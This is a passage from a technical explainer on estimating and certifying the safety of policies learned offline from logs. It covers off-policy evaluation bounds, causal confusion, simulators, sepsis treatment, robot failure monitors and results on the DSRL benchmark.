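and average $D_1$ over the trips. (They write it for discounted rewards.) Both the policy and the model must come from data other than the trips in the average, because otherwise the estimate would reuse the accidents of the sample that shaped them. The name refers to cases where developers have to estimate the action probabilities too. The estimate then approaches the truth as the log grows if either the probabilities or the cost model is right.

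The model removes only the variance that comes from the drivers' choice of action. Jiang and Li note that when outcomes are partly random, the variance can stay large even with a perfect model. This matters when harm is rare. If keeping speed at the junction led to a collision once in a thousand times and braking never did, a perfect model would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%, because nearly all of it comes from whether the log includes one of the few collisions. Jiang and Li also prove that in certain cases no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs. Later estimators accept some bias to reduce variance, or use the data more efficiently. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas and Brunskill, reports errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

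### A limit that holds with high confidence

Developers cannot tell from a single estimate how wrong it might be. The confidence limits described earlier, such as Hoeffding's, apply to outcomes with a known range, and the range of a weighted outcome can be enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example with 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a simple version of MountainCar, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest in the data was about 316, but Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest possible value, which was over a billion.

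Their solution is to replace every weighted return $X_i$ above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one. Let $\bar Y$ be the average of $n$ capped values and $V$ their variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

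A high threshold makes the last term large, while a low one discards too much of the return. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the limit, because the proof requires a threshold that does not depend on the values it caps. In MountainCar, the best threshold was around 100. The 95% lower limits on the same data were:

| Method | Lower limit on the return |
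|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| The same formula without capping | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

Since no return can be below zero, the last two limits are uninformative. The capped limit is close to the estimate, but it took 100,000 trajectories of only 20 steps. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that exact limits of this kind need too much data for fields such as robotics. It says approximate limits from the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log, need about a tenth as much data. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) does not use the weights. It finds all the Q-functions that are consistent with the log at a chosen confidence level and reports the highest and lowest returns among them. To make this computable,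 it considers only a restricted family of functions, so the limits are guaranteed only if the true Q-function belongs to that family.

A limit on the return can also decide whether an algorithm releases a policy at all, as in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015).

To limit harm, developers need an upper limit on the average cost rather than a lower limit on the average return. If the new policy takes an action that the drivers never took, no recorded trip shows the result, and importance weighting counts the missing trips as zero. Zero is the worst possible return, so Thomas and colleagues can show that their lower limit still holds, but it is also the best possible cost, so an upper limit calculated directly from costs could be too low. Developers can correct this by scaling the cost $C$ to lie between 0 and 1 and finding a lower limit $L$ on the average of $1 - C$. The upper limit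 on the average cost is then $1 - L$, and missing trips count as maximum harm.

### When few trips match

Consider a policy that always chooses one action, which the drivers choose with probability 0.9 in every state. The share of recorded trips that match the policy from start to finish falls quickly with their length:

| Steps | Share of trips that match | Matching trips in a log of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
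| 20 | 12% | 1,216 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

A trip has a weight of zero unless the driver and the policy agree at every step. About three out of four logs of 10,000 hundred-step trips would contain no such match. If $C$ is 1 for a trip that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimated collision rate from those logs would be zero. If a log contained one matching trip and it ended in a collision, its weight would be about 37,600 and the estimate would be 3.8 collisions per trip, which is impossible. In the logs without a match, the upper limit based on $1 - C$ would be 100%, so it would at least not understate the risk.

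In this simple case every matching trip has the same weight, so the matching trips are a fair sample of what the policy would do. As calculated earlier, about 3,000 collision-free trips are enough to show a collision rate of at most one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Collecting 3,000 matches would take about 25,000 recorded trips if each has 20 steps, but about 113 million if each has 100. Weighting each harm only by the actions that came before it helps estimate harm early in a trip but does little for harm near the end.

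A policy that rarely departs from the recorded decisions is much easier to evaluate. If it agrees with the drivers on 99.9% of decisions, it matches them at every step in about 90% of hundred-step trips, compared with almost none at 90% agreement.

### How a shortcut can pass

Causal confusion can make these estimates wrong even when the policy agrees with the log in almost every frame. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 30% of trips and the driver always brakes. A dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver brakes, and the policy brakes only when that light is on. The policy would have kept going in the frame where the driver started braking, so each of these trips gets a weight of zero. The other 70% of trips have a weight of one but contain no pedestrians, so the estimated collision rate is zero even though the policy would hit people.

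The average weight can reveal missing overlap between the policy and the log. It should be close to one, but here it is 0.7 because 30% of what the policy would do has no counterpart in the log. The drivers never kept going when a pedestrian stepped out, so overlap is missing in the situation that matters. An estimate that divides by the sum of the weights hides this gap, while the upper limit based on $1 - C$ counts the missing 30% as collisions.

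Suppose the camera takes each picture just after the driver's foot moves, so the dashboard light and the action agree in every frame. The shortcut policy then matches the driver on every trip. Every weight is one, so the average weight looks perfect, and the estimate equals the driver's own collision rate. But on a live trip, this policy would never start to brake. The log has no frame that shows a pedestrian while the dashboard light is off, whether the driver braked or not. The calculation also assumes that the recorded state existed before the action, which is false here because the driver's action had already changed the picture.

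The doubly robust estimator does not solve this problem. Its model is also fitted without records of a pedestrian with the light off, so its predictions for that situation are extrapolations, and the log contains no data to correct them.

A log can also seem to cover every situation a policy will face even when release conditions differ from recording conditions. The robots that learned to pack burgers matched their demonstrations well, and an estimate from those demonstrations would have been good, but it would have applied only to trays that start with two burgers.

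### Models and simulators

Developers can also fit a model of how the world responds, run the policy in it and count the harm. No recorded trip has to match the policy from start to finish, so the estimate varies less than one made by reweighting trips. Jiang and Li report that when each state and action appears often enough in the data, such estimates have little bias and often outperform the alternatives. But with camera images, most situations never recur exactly, and the model has to generalise. The resulting bias is hard to measure from the data, so Jiang and Li do not consider these estimates trustworthy evidence of safety.

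Small errors in a model's predictions can add up over many steps. Jiang and Li analyse a variant of their estimator that relies on a model's predictions of the next state. Its bias is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}\sum_t \gamma^t$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value the model predicts. With an error of 0.01, values of at most 1 and 100 undiscounted steps, this bound is 1, so an estimated collision rate of zero would be compatible with any true rate.

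A model trained on the same log as the policy may also share the policy's mistakes. If every recorded driver braked for pedestrians, the model has no example of a car that kept going. It may have learned that cars slow down when a pedestrian is in the road, whatever the driver does, and so predict a safe outcome for a policy that never brakes. In world B of the hospital example, a model fitted to the log would predict that the drug harms 10% of patients, the same error that leads the policy to favor the drug. Setting aside part of the log for testing removes errors that come from chance, but not errors present throughout the log.

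A simulator built from physics is not shaped by the drivers' habits, but it contains its engineers' assumptions about friction, sensors and how people behave. The choice of simulator can change the result. In the tests by Gao and colleagues described earlier, driving systems passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the system and on which simulator reconstructed the junction.

Developers can check a simulator without running the new policy by running the behaviour policy, or an estimate of it, in the simulator and comparing the harm with that in the log. This tests the simulator only in situations that the drivers reached. Checking it for new policies requires real runs of several policies, and the comparison should include the level of harm as well as the ranking. Suppose three policies have simulated collision rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and real rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The simulated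 ranking is correct, but all three policies would pass a 4% limit in simulation even though their real rates exceed it.

### Confidence intervals with synthetic data

Several researchers have used generative models to improve off-policy estimates by producing synthetic trajectories that fill gaps in a log. More synthetic data makes an ordinary confidence interval narrower even if the data is wrong. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods whose intervals allow for errors in the synthetic data.

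CP-Gen estimates the new policy's return from a particular starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. It trains a generator of synthetic trajectories on half of the log. To measure the generator's errors, it pairs real trajectories from the other half with synthetic ones from the same starting state and records the differences in return. Because the real trajectories come from the old policy, it weights these differences to reflect the new one. It then takes the range that contains, say, the central 95% of the weighted differences and adds it to the average synthetic return. If the synthetic trajectories for patients at one stage have an average return of 80 and the range of differences runs from −12 to 5, the interval is 68 to 85.

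The other method, DR-PPI, estimates the average over all starting states. It builds on the doubly robust estimator and on prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a few observed outcomes:

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{known}} - \bar f_{\text{known}}\big).$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average prediction over a large set of cases, and $\bar Y_{\text{known}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{known}}$ are the average outcome and average prediction over the few cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model predicts an average harm rate of 2% across 100,000 cases. For 1,000 cases with known outcomes, it predicted 3% and the true rate was 5%. The corrected estimate is $2 + (5 - 3) = 4\%$. Averaging over the large set keeps the estimate stable, and the correction from the small set removes the model's bias. DR-PPI also has to generate the whole trajectories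 whose returns it predicts, and it reweights the real returns because the old policy produced them.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the intervals reach the stated confidence level, either as the data grows without limit or within a small margin for finite samples. The proofs assume that the action probabilities are known. They tested the methods on inventory control, robot control, a sepsis simulator and MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The intervals consistently contained the true value, unlike those from earlier methods that used synthetic data, and were at least as narrow as intervals from real data alone.

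The correction still depends on real trajectories that resemble what the new policy would do. With 0.3 matching trips in the log, there is almost nothing to compare the synthetic trips with. Synthetic data can therefore improve the estimate only when the log already contains some trips like those the new policy would produce.

### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Doctors give fluids to raise the patient's blood pressure. If that fails, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it directly. More than 40% of patients who reach this stage die in hospital. Doctors do not agree on the best balance between the two treatments. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system built by researchers at Imperial College London that uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatments for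 patients with sepsis.

Even a large log of sepsis treatment may contain few patients who were treated as a new policy would have treated them. Suppose doctors reconsider the doses every four hours for three days, which is 18 decisions, and the policy agrees with them 70% of the time. Only 0.16% of patients would then have received the policy's treatment throughout, or about 16 in a log of 10,000. If one of these 16 had died instead of surviving, the estimated death rate would rise by about six percentage points.

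Researchers sometimes simply compare outcomes between patients whose treatment matched an algorithm's recommendations and patients whose treatment didn't. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* discusses an algorithm by Su and colleagues that recommends how much fluid to give. Patients whose doctors gave close to the recommended amount had the lowest death rate, but a useless algorithm could produce the same pattern. Suppose an algorithm recommends two litres for everybody. Doctors give about two litres to 800 moderately ill patients, of whom 10% die, and much more to 200 severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. The death rate is lower where treatment matches the recommendation because those patients were less ill. Adjusting for recorded signs of illness removes this bias only if there is no hidden confounder. The editorial describes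 the clinical usefulness of Su and colleagues' algorithm as limited because nobody had tested it in a prospective study, which follows new patients.

Five years after the AI Clinician was published in 2018, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described a "severe evaluation challenge", partly because doctors do not fully understand sepsis. It is hard to judge both individual treatments while the policy is learning and the final policy. They propose another off-policy estimate and a reward that combines the main causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. A richer reward can make learning easier, but the same hidden confounding can still bias an estimate made from old records. The intensive-care method of Sharma and colleagues is easier to evaluate from records because it defers to the doctors on more than 95% of decisions,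 so most of the recorded treatment matches what it would do. The doctors' unrecorded reasons can still bias the comparison on the remaining decisions.

### Silent operation beside a human

In silent operation, the policy receives live inputs while a person drives or chooses the treatment. The computer stores what the policy would have done, but nobody acts on it. Developers can see how often current conditions differ from the log, find cases where the policy's choice differs from the person's, and ask experts to judge them. They also get new records that the policy could not have learned from, which they can use for the estimates above.

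Silent operation is a form of open-loop evaluation because the policy's choices have no effect, so it does not reveal how errors compound. It can also hide reliance on the dashboard light. The human driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light comes on, and the policy then chooses to brake too. The only sign of this reliance is that the policy disagrees with the driver for one frame at the start of each braking episode, which could easily be mistaken for a short reaction time. To expose the fault, developers would have to check who braked first or edit the light out of the image.

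Once the policy takes control, a supervisor can intervene, and a monitor can help decide when. Many monitors raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) shows why unfamiliarity is a poor sign of danger. A policy controlling two simulated robots successfully closed 41% of the boxes whose sizes were unfamiliar. Three monitors that compared camera images with earlier successful runs raised an alarm on all of these successes as well as on the failures, so their alarms did not distinguish between the two.

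Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks for two kinds of failure. Robot policies of this type predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap in time. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping predictions differ and adds up the differences over the run. A large total means the planned actions keep changing. Separately, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, checks whether the robot is making progress. This catches failures in which the robot's actions are consistent but wrong. In tests where most failures were of this second kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them, and the two checks together caught 93%.

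To set the alarm threshold for the consistency check, Agia runs the policy, keeps the successful runs and chooses a level that only 5% of them exceed. This limits false alarms on similar runs, but it does not guarantee that the monitor catches any particular share of failures, because that would require examples of failure. Developers cannot calibrate the monitor from the log alone because they must first run the policy.

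On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, and the vision-language model in these experiments took 14 seconds to answer a query. Agia notes that the system detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. That may be fast enough for a robot pushing a chair, but would often be too late for a car. A policy that drives steadily towards a pedestrian might also pass the consistency check, because its plan never changes.

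### Exact limits from supervised runs

Runs of the finished policy allow a much simpler calculation than any estimate from the log. If the true failure rate is $p$ and runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the upper limit

$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

If a policy completes 299 runs without failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would have slightly less than a 5% chance of completing them all. If one run fails, developers need 473 runs in total to reach the same limit. They should set the number of runs in advance, since continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. If they retrain the policy after a failure, the count starts again. A run in which a supervisor takes over to prevent harm has to count as a failure; otherwise,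 the limit applies to the policy and supervisor together.

This calculation needs no action probabilities, overlap or causal assumptions, but the test conditions must represent those after release. If all 299 runs take place in dry weather, the limit does not apply to snow.

Haroon and Fleming used this kind of limit for the figures quoted earlier. At 90% confidence, pooled across the fifteen tasks, the upper limit on the chance of an over-budget episode was 0.224 for policies trained on their filtered data and 0.627 for policies cloned from the whole logs. For the filtered data, they ran 100 episodes for each of five training runs per task. Policies cloned from the trajectories that were truly within budget had a limit of 0.243, so the filtered data produced policies about as safe as those from perfect labels.

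The pooled figure combines tasks with very different limits. The limit was 0.005 for Ant, where none of the 500 episodes had an excess, and 0.867 for the navigation task PointCircle2. Each task's limit applies to a policy picked at random from five training runs, but a developer releases a single policy. If 100 episodes of that policy had no excess, the limit would be about 0.023 instead of 0.005.

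Putting an upper limit on the average cost takes more runs, because a single episode's cost can be as high as 1,000. Haroon and Fleming used the upper-limit version of the formula that Thomas and colleagues later capped. With 100 episodes, the formula's last term alone is about 71, well above the budgets of 20 and 25. With 2,000 episodes, it falls to 3.5. After running each policy 2,000 more times, they could certify that the average cost was within budget for all five training runs on ten of the fifteen tasks. The measured average was within budget on twelve.

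PointCircle1 was one of the two tasks that met the budget by this measure but did not get a certificate. Three of its five policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two exceeded the budget of 25, with average costs of 27.6 and 59.1. Across all tasks, the size of the training selection, the share of the log it included and the share of the selection that was unsafe each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between training runs. Haroon and Fleming conclude that developers have to run a policy to find out whether it exceeds the budget.

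## Comparing curated with standard training

Developers who cannot run their own policies have to choose a training method based on comparisons that researchers ran in simulation. Such a comparison is informative only if the methods differ in one respect at a time and none benefits from a test the developers could not carry out themselves.

### Controls for a fair comparison

To measure what curation contributes, researchers should train the same network twice, once on the full log and once on the curated selection from it. They also need to control the amount of training. Haroon and Fleming cloned each selection for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 512. That comes to about 195,000 updates for a log of a million transitions, but only about 29,000 for a selection of 15% of it. If the two policies then behave differently, the shorter training might be the reason.

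Training on a random selection of the same size controls for the smaller number of examples and updates in curated training. Training on the trajectories with the highest returns shows whether the filter improves on selecting by return alone. A policy cloned from the trajectories that were truly within budget shows roughly what perfect labels would have achieved.

Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds. When Haroon and Fleming filtered the uncertified Hopper selection for reward, the average cost was 82, but one run had a cost of 289. Liu and colleagues recommend judging cost before reward, since a policy can often get more reward by exceeding the cost limit. Reward still matters among policies that stay within the limit, because a robot that never moves may do so too.

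Tests of causal confusion need a separate score for cases in which the correlation breaks. If a test had the same mix of goals as the maze log of Gupta and colleagues, a policy that always went to the usual corner would lose only about three percentage points. Gupta and colleagues gave uniform and active sampling the same number of Q-networks, so that number could not explain the difference in their results.

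### Choosing checkpoints and settings without live runs

Suppose a researcher saves ten versions of a policy during training, and three of them stay within the safety budget. If the researcher runs all ten and reports the best, the method looks safe. A developer who can't test them live and has to pick one at random has only a 30% chance of releasing a safe policy. The researcher's result depends on live testing as well as the training method.

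The chosen version's measured cost is also likely to be lower than its true cost. Suppose all ten versions have a true average cost of 25 and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The lowest of ten independent measurements will average about 17, which would appear to meet a budget of 20. Researchers should therefore run the chosen version again on new episodes before reporting its cost.

The simplest offline rule is to fix the settings and the stopping point in advance and release the last version. According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier work on causal confusion stopped training once the loss was low enough and tested the last version. Haroon and Fleming used the same settings for all fifteen of their main tasks, then kept them for five tasks from another simulator, and the resulting policies met the budget on all five. Fixed settings make a comparison fair, but they may still be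 wrong for a new problem.

Held-out loss can help developers choose between clones if they also score the cases that break a suspected correlation. Otherwise the loss can be lower for the worse policy, as it was in Pong. Developers can also estimate each candidate's collision rate from recorded trips that they kept out of training. To limit the overall chance of error to 5% across 20 candidates, they can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error. Showing a collision rate of at most one in a thousand then takes about 6,000 matching trips without a collision, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single candidate. Only policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour will have enough matching trips.

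Developers can choose cautious values for some settings without running the policy. For example, a constrained decision transformer (CDT) accepts a target for total cost, so a developer can set the target below the allowed limit. A lower target may reduce reward, and it helps only if the policy responds to the target.

### The DSRL benchmark

Many comparisons of safe offline learning use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a later example. DSRL contains over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks:

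| Simulator and type of task | Tasks | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 |
| SafetyGymnasium, speed limits | 5 | 11,399 |
| BulletSafetyGym, running and circling | 8 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive, driving | 9 | 9,000 |

In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, the name of each navigation task combines the robot, the task and the difficulty. PointGoal1 is the easier version of the Goal task for the Point robot.

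DSRL divides a policy's cost by the budget, so a score above 1 means the policy went over budget. Liu and colleagues average this score over three budgets, three seeds and 20 test episodes. The average can hide a failure at the strictest budget. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, policies with costs of 15, 16 and 16 would score 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, for an average of 0.9, which counts as safe. Haroon and Fleming avoid this by using one budget per task.

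In the first results, ordinary cloning of the whole log had an average cost score of 2.30 across fifteen SafetyGymnasium tasks. Cloning only the safe trajectories lowered this to 0.60, but also lowered the average reward score from 0.34 to 0.27. CDT had a higher reward score than the clone of safe trajectories, 0.48, but also a higher cost score, 1.01. On three MetaDrive tasks, CDT had the lower cost score, 0.59, while the clone of safe trajectories had 1.20 because it failed badly on one task.

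Methods based on Q-functions were often either unsafe or too cautious. CPQ, which penalises unfamiliar actions, had a cost score of 12.51 on one Button task but earned almost no reward in MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost. A small error in the Q-function rarely affects the overall result in ordinary offline learning, but when the policy has to stay within a cost limit, a slight underestimate of the cost can remove the penalty for harm, and an overestimate can make the policy avoid useful actions.

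The benchmark also lets researchers make the logs worse by thinning out the data, removing trajectories with particular rewards and costs, or relabeling dangerous trajectories as safe and high-reward. With more of these false labels, CPQ earned less reward and acted less safely on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. Most algorithms became safer with more data, though CDT performed well with small logs.

### Results on fifteen tasks

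Haroon and Fleming compared methods on five speed-limit tasks with a budget of 20 and ten navigation tasks with a budget of 25. They trained their own policies and most of the controls with five seeds, but CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE with three. In the table, "calibrated filter" refers to their full procedure, including the selections it could not certify.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
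|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter, then cloning | 1,000 comparisons and 200 labels | 12 |
| Cloning of truly safe trajectories | A label for every trajectory | 12 |
| CDT | A cost for every step | 5 |
| CPQ | A cost for every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | A cost for every step | 2 |
| Cloning of truly safe segments | A label for every segment | 2 |
| Cloning of the whole log | None | 2 |
| Cloning of a random selection | None, apart from its size | 1 |
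| Cloning of the highest returns | None, apart from its size | 0 |

The random and high-return selections had as many trajectories as the log had safe ones. Policies cloned from the same number of trajectories chosen by the learned safety score were clearly under the cost limit on eleven tasks and right at it, with a cost of about 20, on Hopper. Smaller datasets alone did not make the policies safe, so the filter works because of which trajectories it keeps.

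Training on only the data with the *lowest* returns stayed within budget on eight tasks, so part of the benefit on this benchmark could come from avoiding high-return behaviour. But this approach failed on four of the five speed-limit tasks, where selecting data by the learned score did much better.

The comparison with CDT depends on its cost target and on the choice of tasks. In the main table, the target equals the budget. Haroon and Fleming also tried lower targets, and a target of 5 for every task would have brought the total to seven:

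| Type of task | Number of tasks | Calibrated filter | CDT, target equal to budget | CDT, target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Goal and Button | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The filter's whole advantage comes from the Goal and Button tasks, where changing the target hardly affected CDT. On PointButton1, CDT's cost stayed near 100 whatever the target. On the other seven tasks, CDT with a target of 5 did better than the filter. With a target of 2, it also met the budget on all five BulletSafetyGym tasks and earned much more reward than the filtered policies. CDT could have come out ahead on a benchmark with fewer Goal and Button tasks.

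Filtering often reduced the reward considerably. On PointGoal1, a policy cloned from the whole log earned 17.5 with a cost of 37, and the calibrated filter's policy earned 7.2 with a cost of 9. The budget was 25, so the filter gave up more reward than necessary. On HalfCheetah, CDT earned 2,756 and the filtered policy earned 2,124, although both were well within budget. On three of the four Button tasks, the filtered policies met the budget but earned between −1 and 1.

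Some of the competing methods' successes are no more useful. For example, a count of safe tasks includes CPQ's policy for the four-legged Ant because its cost of zero was within the budget. But that policy had a reward of −3,000, while most other methods earned over 2,000.

The comparisons of clips contributed only modestly to safety. A classifier trained on the 200 over-budget labels alone led to safe policies on eleven tasks. With 50 labels the number was also eleven, and with 400 it was thirteen. Training on the numeric cost of each of the 200 trajectories instead of a yes-or-no label raised the number to twelve, a difference small enough to be chance.

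The same comparisons were less useful for training a policy directly. Contrastive preference learning, which does this, met the budget on four tasks.

The clone of truly safe trajectories is also a less reliable guide to the best achievable safety than it seems. Haroon and Fleming write that every method failed on PointCircle2, where this clone had a cost of 44, but their other results include a cost of 10 for CDT with a target of 5 and 13 for the classifier trained on 400 labels. The log therefore contained enough information for a safe policy, even though cloning every safe trajectory did not produce one.

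### Retraining CDT on the selected data

CDT and a clone differ in architecture as well as in data. To isolate the effect of the data, Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on selections that their procedure had certified, using three selections for each of four tasks and three seeds for each selection. All 36 runs stayed within budget, including nine on selections that were in fact more than 25% unsafe, some of them considerably.

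CDT had already met the budget on two of these tasks when trained on the full log, so only the 18 runs on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 show the selection bringing it within budget. On those tasks, training on the main certified selection instead of the full log reduced its cost from about 37 to between 5 and 7. CDT normally adds artificial examples during training, which was impossible with the selected data. Haroon and Fleming therefore also trained it on the full log without these examples, and its costs on the two tasks were still 52 and 47. This is good evidence that the selection caused the reduction.

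The rescued policies lost most of their reward. On PointGoal1, CDT's reward fell from 20.2 to 5.2, while a simple clone of certified data earned 7.5. On CarGoal1, CDT's reward fell from 26.1 to 7.5, compared with 8.5 for the clone. CDT, though more sophisticated, therefore had no advantage over the clone on these two tasks once the data was clean.

When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40% of a selection to be unsafe, CDT stayed within budget on only 14 of 24 selections, while clones trained on the same selections stayed within budget on 22. On one of the looser PointGoal1 selections, CDT had a cost of about 42, worse than the 37 it had when trained on the whole log.

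Clean data also failed to help in some cases. On CarRun, CDT exceeded the budget in one of three runs even though only 5% of the selection was unsafe. A policy cloned from the whole CarRun log was already safe, so the problem came from how CDT learned. On Walker2d, contrastive preference learning stayed within budget with the full log but exceeded it with all three certified selections, probably because they were too small.

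### Why learners that seek high returns need cleaner data

In all fifteen logs, trajectories with higher rewards also tended to have higher costs, though the link was weak on some tasks. Cloning weights every selected trajectory equally, so a minority of unsafe ones has limited influence. A learner that optimizes for high returns gives unsafe trajectories more influence, because they are often among the most rewarding.

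The effect is easiest to calculate for return-weighted cloning, a method that Haroon and Fleming also tested. It draws trajectories with weights between $e^{-\kappa}$ and $e^{\kappa}$, with the largest weights on the highest returns. If a share $\alpha$ of the selection is unsafe, their share of the training examples can rise to

$$\frac{e^{2\kappa}\alpha}{e^{2\kappa}\alpha + 1 - \alpha}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, weighting could turn a selection that is 25% unsafe into one that is 71% unsafe. To guarantee that the weighted share of unsafe data stays below 25%, the developers would have to start with a selection that is at most 4.3% unsafe.

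This is the worst case, in which every unsafe trajectory has the highest weight and every safe one the lowest. Actual results were milder. The table gives average costs on HalfCheetah, where the budget is 20:

| Unsafe share of the selection | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 2$ | $\kappa = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 33.7% | 7.2 | 16.1 | 25.1 |

The cleaner selection worked even with the strongest preference for reward. CDT works differently but has a similar weakness. If a user asks for high reward and low cost, but the log contains no trajectory with both, the network may imitate the unsafe trajectories that earned high reward.

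### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Cloning did well in these comparisons, but earlier theory gives reasons to prefer offline reinforcement learning for some logs. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two when the total reward of an episode cannot exceed 1. Let $C^*$ be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the log. If the best policy produced the log, $C^* = 1$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

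$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of an episode. The second bound is for a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

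With 50 states, an effective length of 100, 500,000 transitions and a perfect expert, the upper limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. If $C^*$ rises to 1.02, the limit for cloning rises to 1.01, which rules out nothing, while the limit for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More data would not remove the first term for cloning, because a clone copies the expert's faults however many examples it has. These are upper limits, so they do not show that a clone would do this badly.

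Kumar and colleagues prove that, given data from a perfect expert and no further assumptions, no method can improve much on cloning in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning can do better if only a few states require one particular action. On an empty road, for example, many small steering movements are harmless, and the rewards can help a learner find where precision matters. Offline reinforcement learning can also do better on long tasks when the data is noisy, because the log then contains mistakes and their consequences. Kumar and colleagues report that their experiments with robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games support these predictions.

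Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite some studies in which offline reinforcement learning did better, by joining good parts of different trajectories, and others in which cloning the best trajectories did better. They also cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found that cloning is the better choice when researchers can run only a few policies to compare settings. A developer who cannot test live is an extreme case, because they can run none.

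Later work strengthens the case for cloning in some respects. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under the conditions described in the first section, a clone's shortfall need not grow with the length of the episode. The DSRL results also show that selecting good trajectories before cloning can be safer than estimating costs with a Q-function, although plain cloning of the mixed logs met the cost budget on only two of fifteen tasks. The DSRL findings do not contradict those of Kumar and colleagues, whose theory covers reward without a cost budget and whose results compare learners, while filtering changes the training data.

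If a developer cannot run live tests and the log contains enough complete, safe trajectories, cloning a selection of them is the better starting point. If good behaviour appears only in fragments of trajectories, cloning whole trajectories cannot combine those fragments. Offline reinforcement learning might, but the developer would then depend much more on the value estimates and on a way to check the finished policy.

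### What simulated comparisons leave untested

The DSRL logs came from trained policies in the same simulators that researchers use for testing, so a correlation in the logs usually still holds during the test. A policy could therefore rely on a spurious cue and still meet the cost budget on all fifteen tasks. Gupta and colleagues tested broken correlations, but they measured reward without a cost budget. Neither comparison shows whether safety filtering reduces or worsens causal confusion.

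Safety may also be unusually easy to recognise in these tasks. On four of the five speed-limit tasks, the input that most influenced the learned safety score was the one that defines the cost. When Haroon and Fleming trained the classifier on about 2,000 states instead of 200,000, the resulting policies met the budget on ten tasks, down from eleven. A camera image of a road does not directly measure danger, so a filter may need many more labels with such images.

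Human demonstrators would differ in skill, act for unrecorded reasons and disagree about what counts as unsafe. Liu and colleagues ask other researchers to contribute real-world datasets for this kind of comparison.

The tests also include too few episodes to detect rare, severe harm reliably. Haroon and Fleming ran 500 per task, and even 500 without a collision would not show that a policy met the driving example's limit of one per thousand trips.
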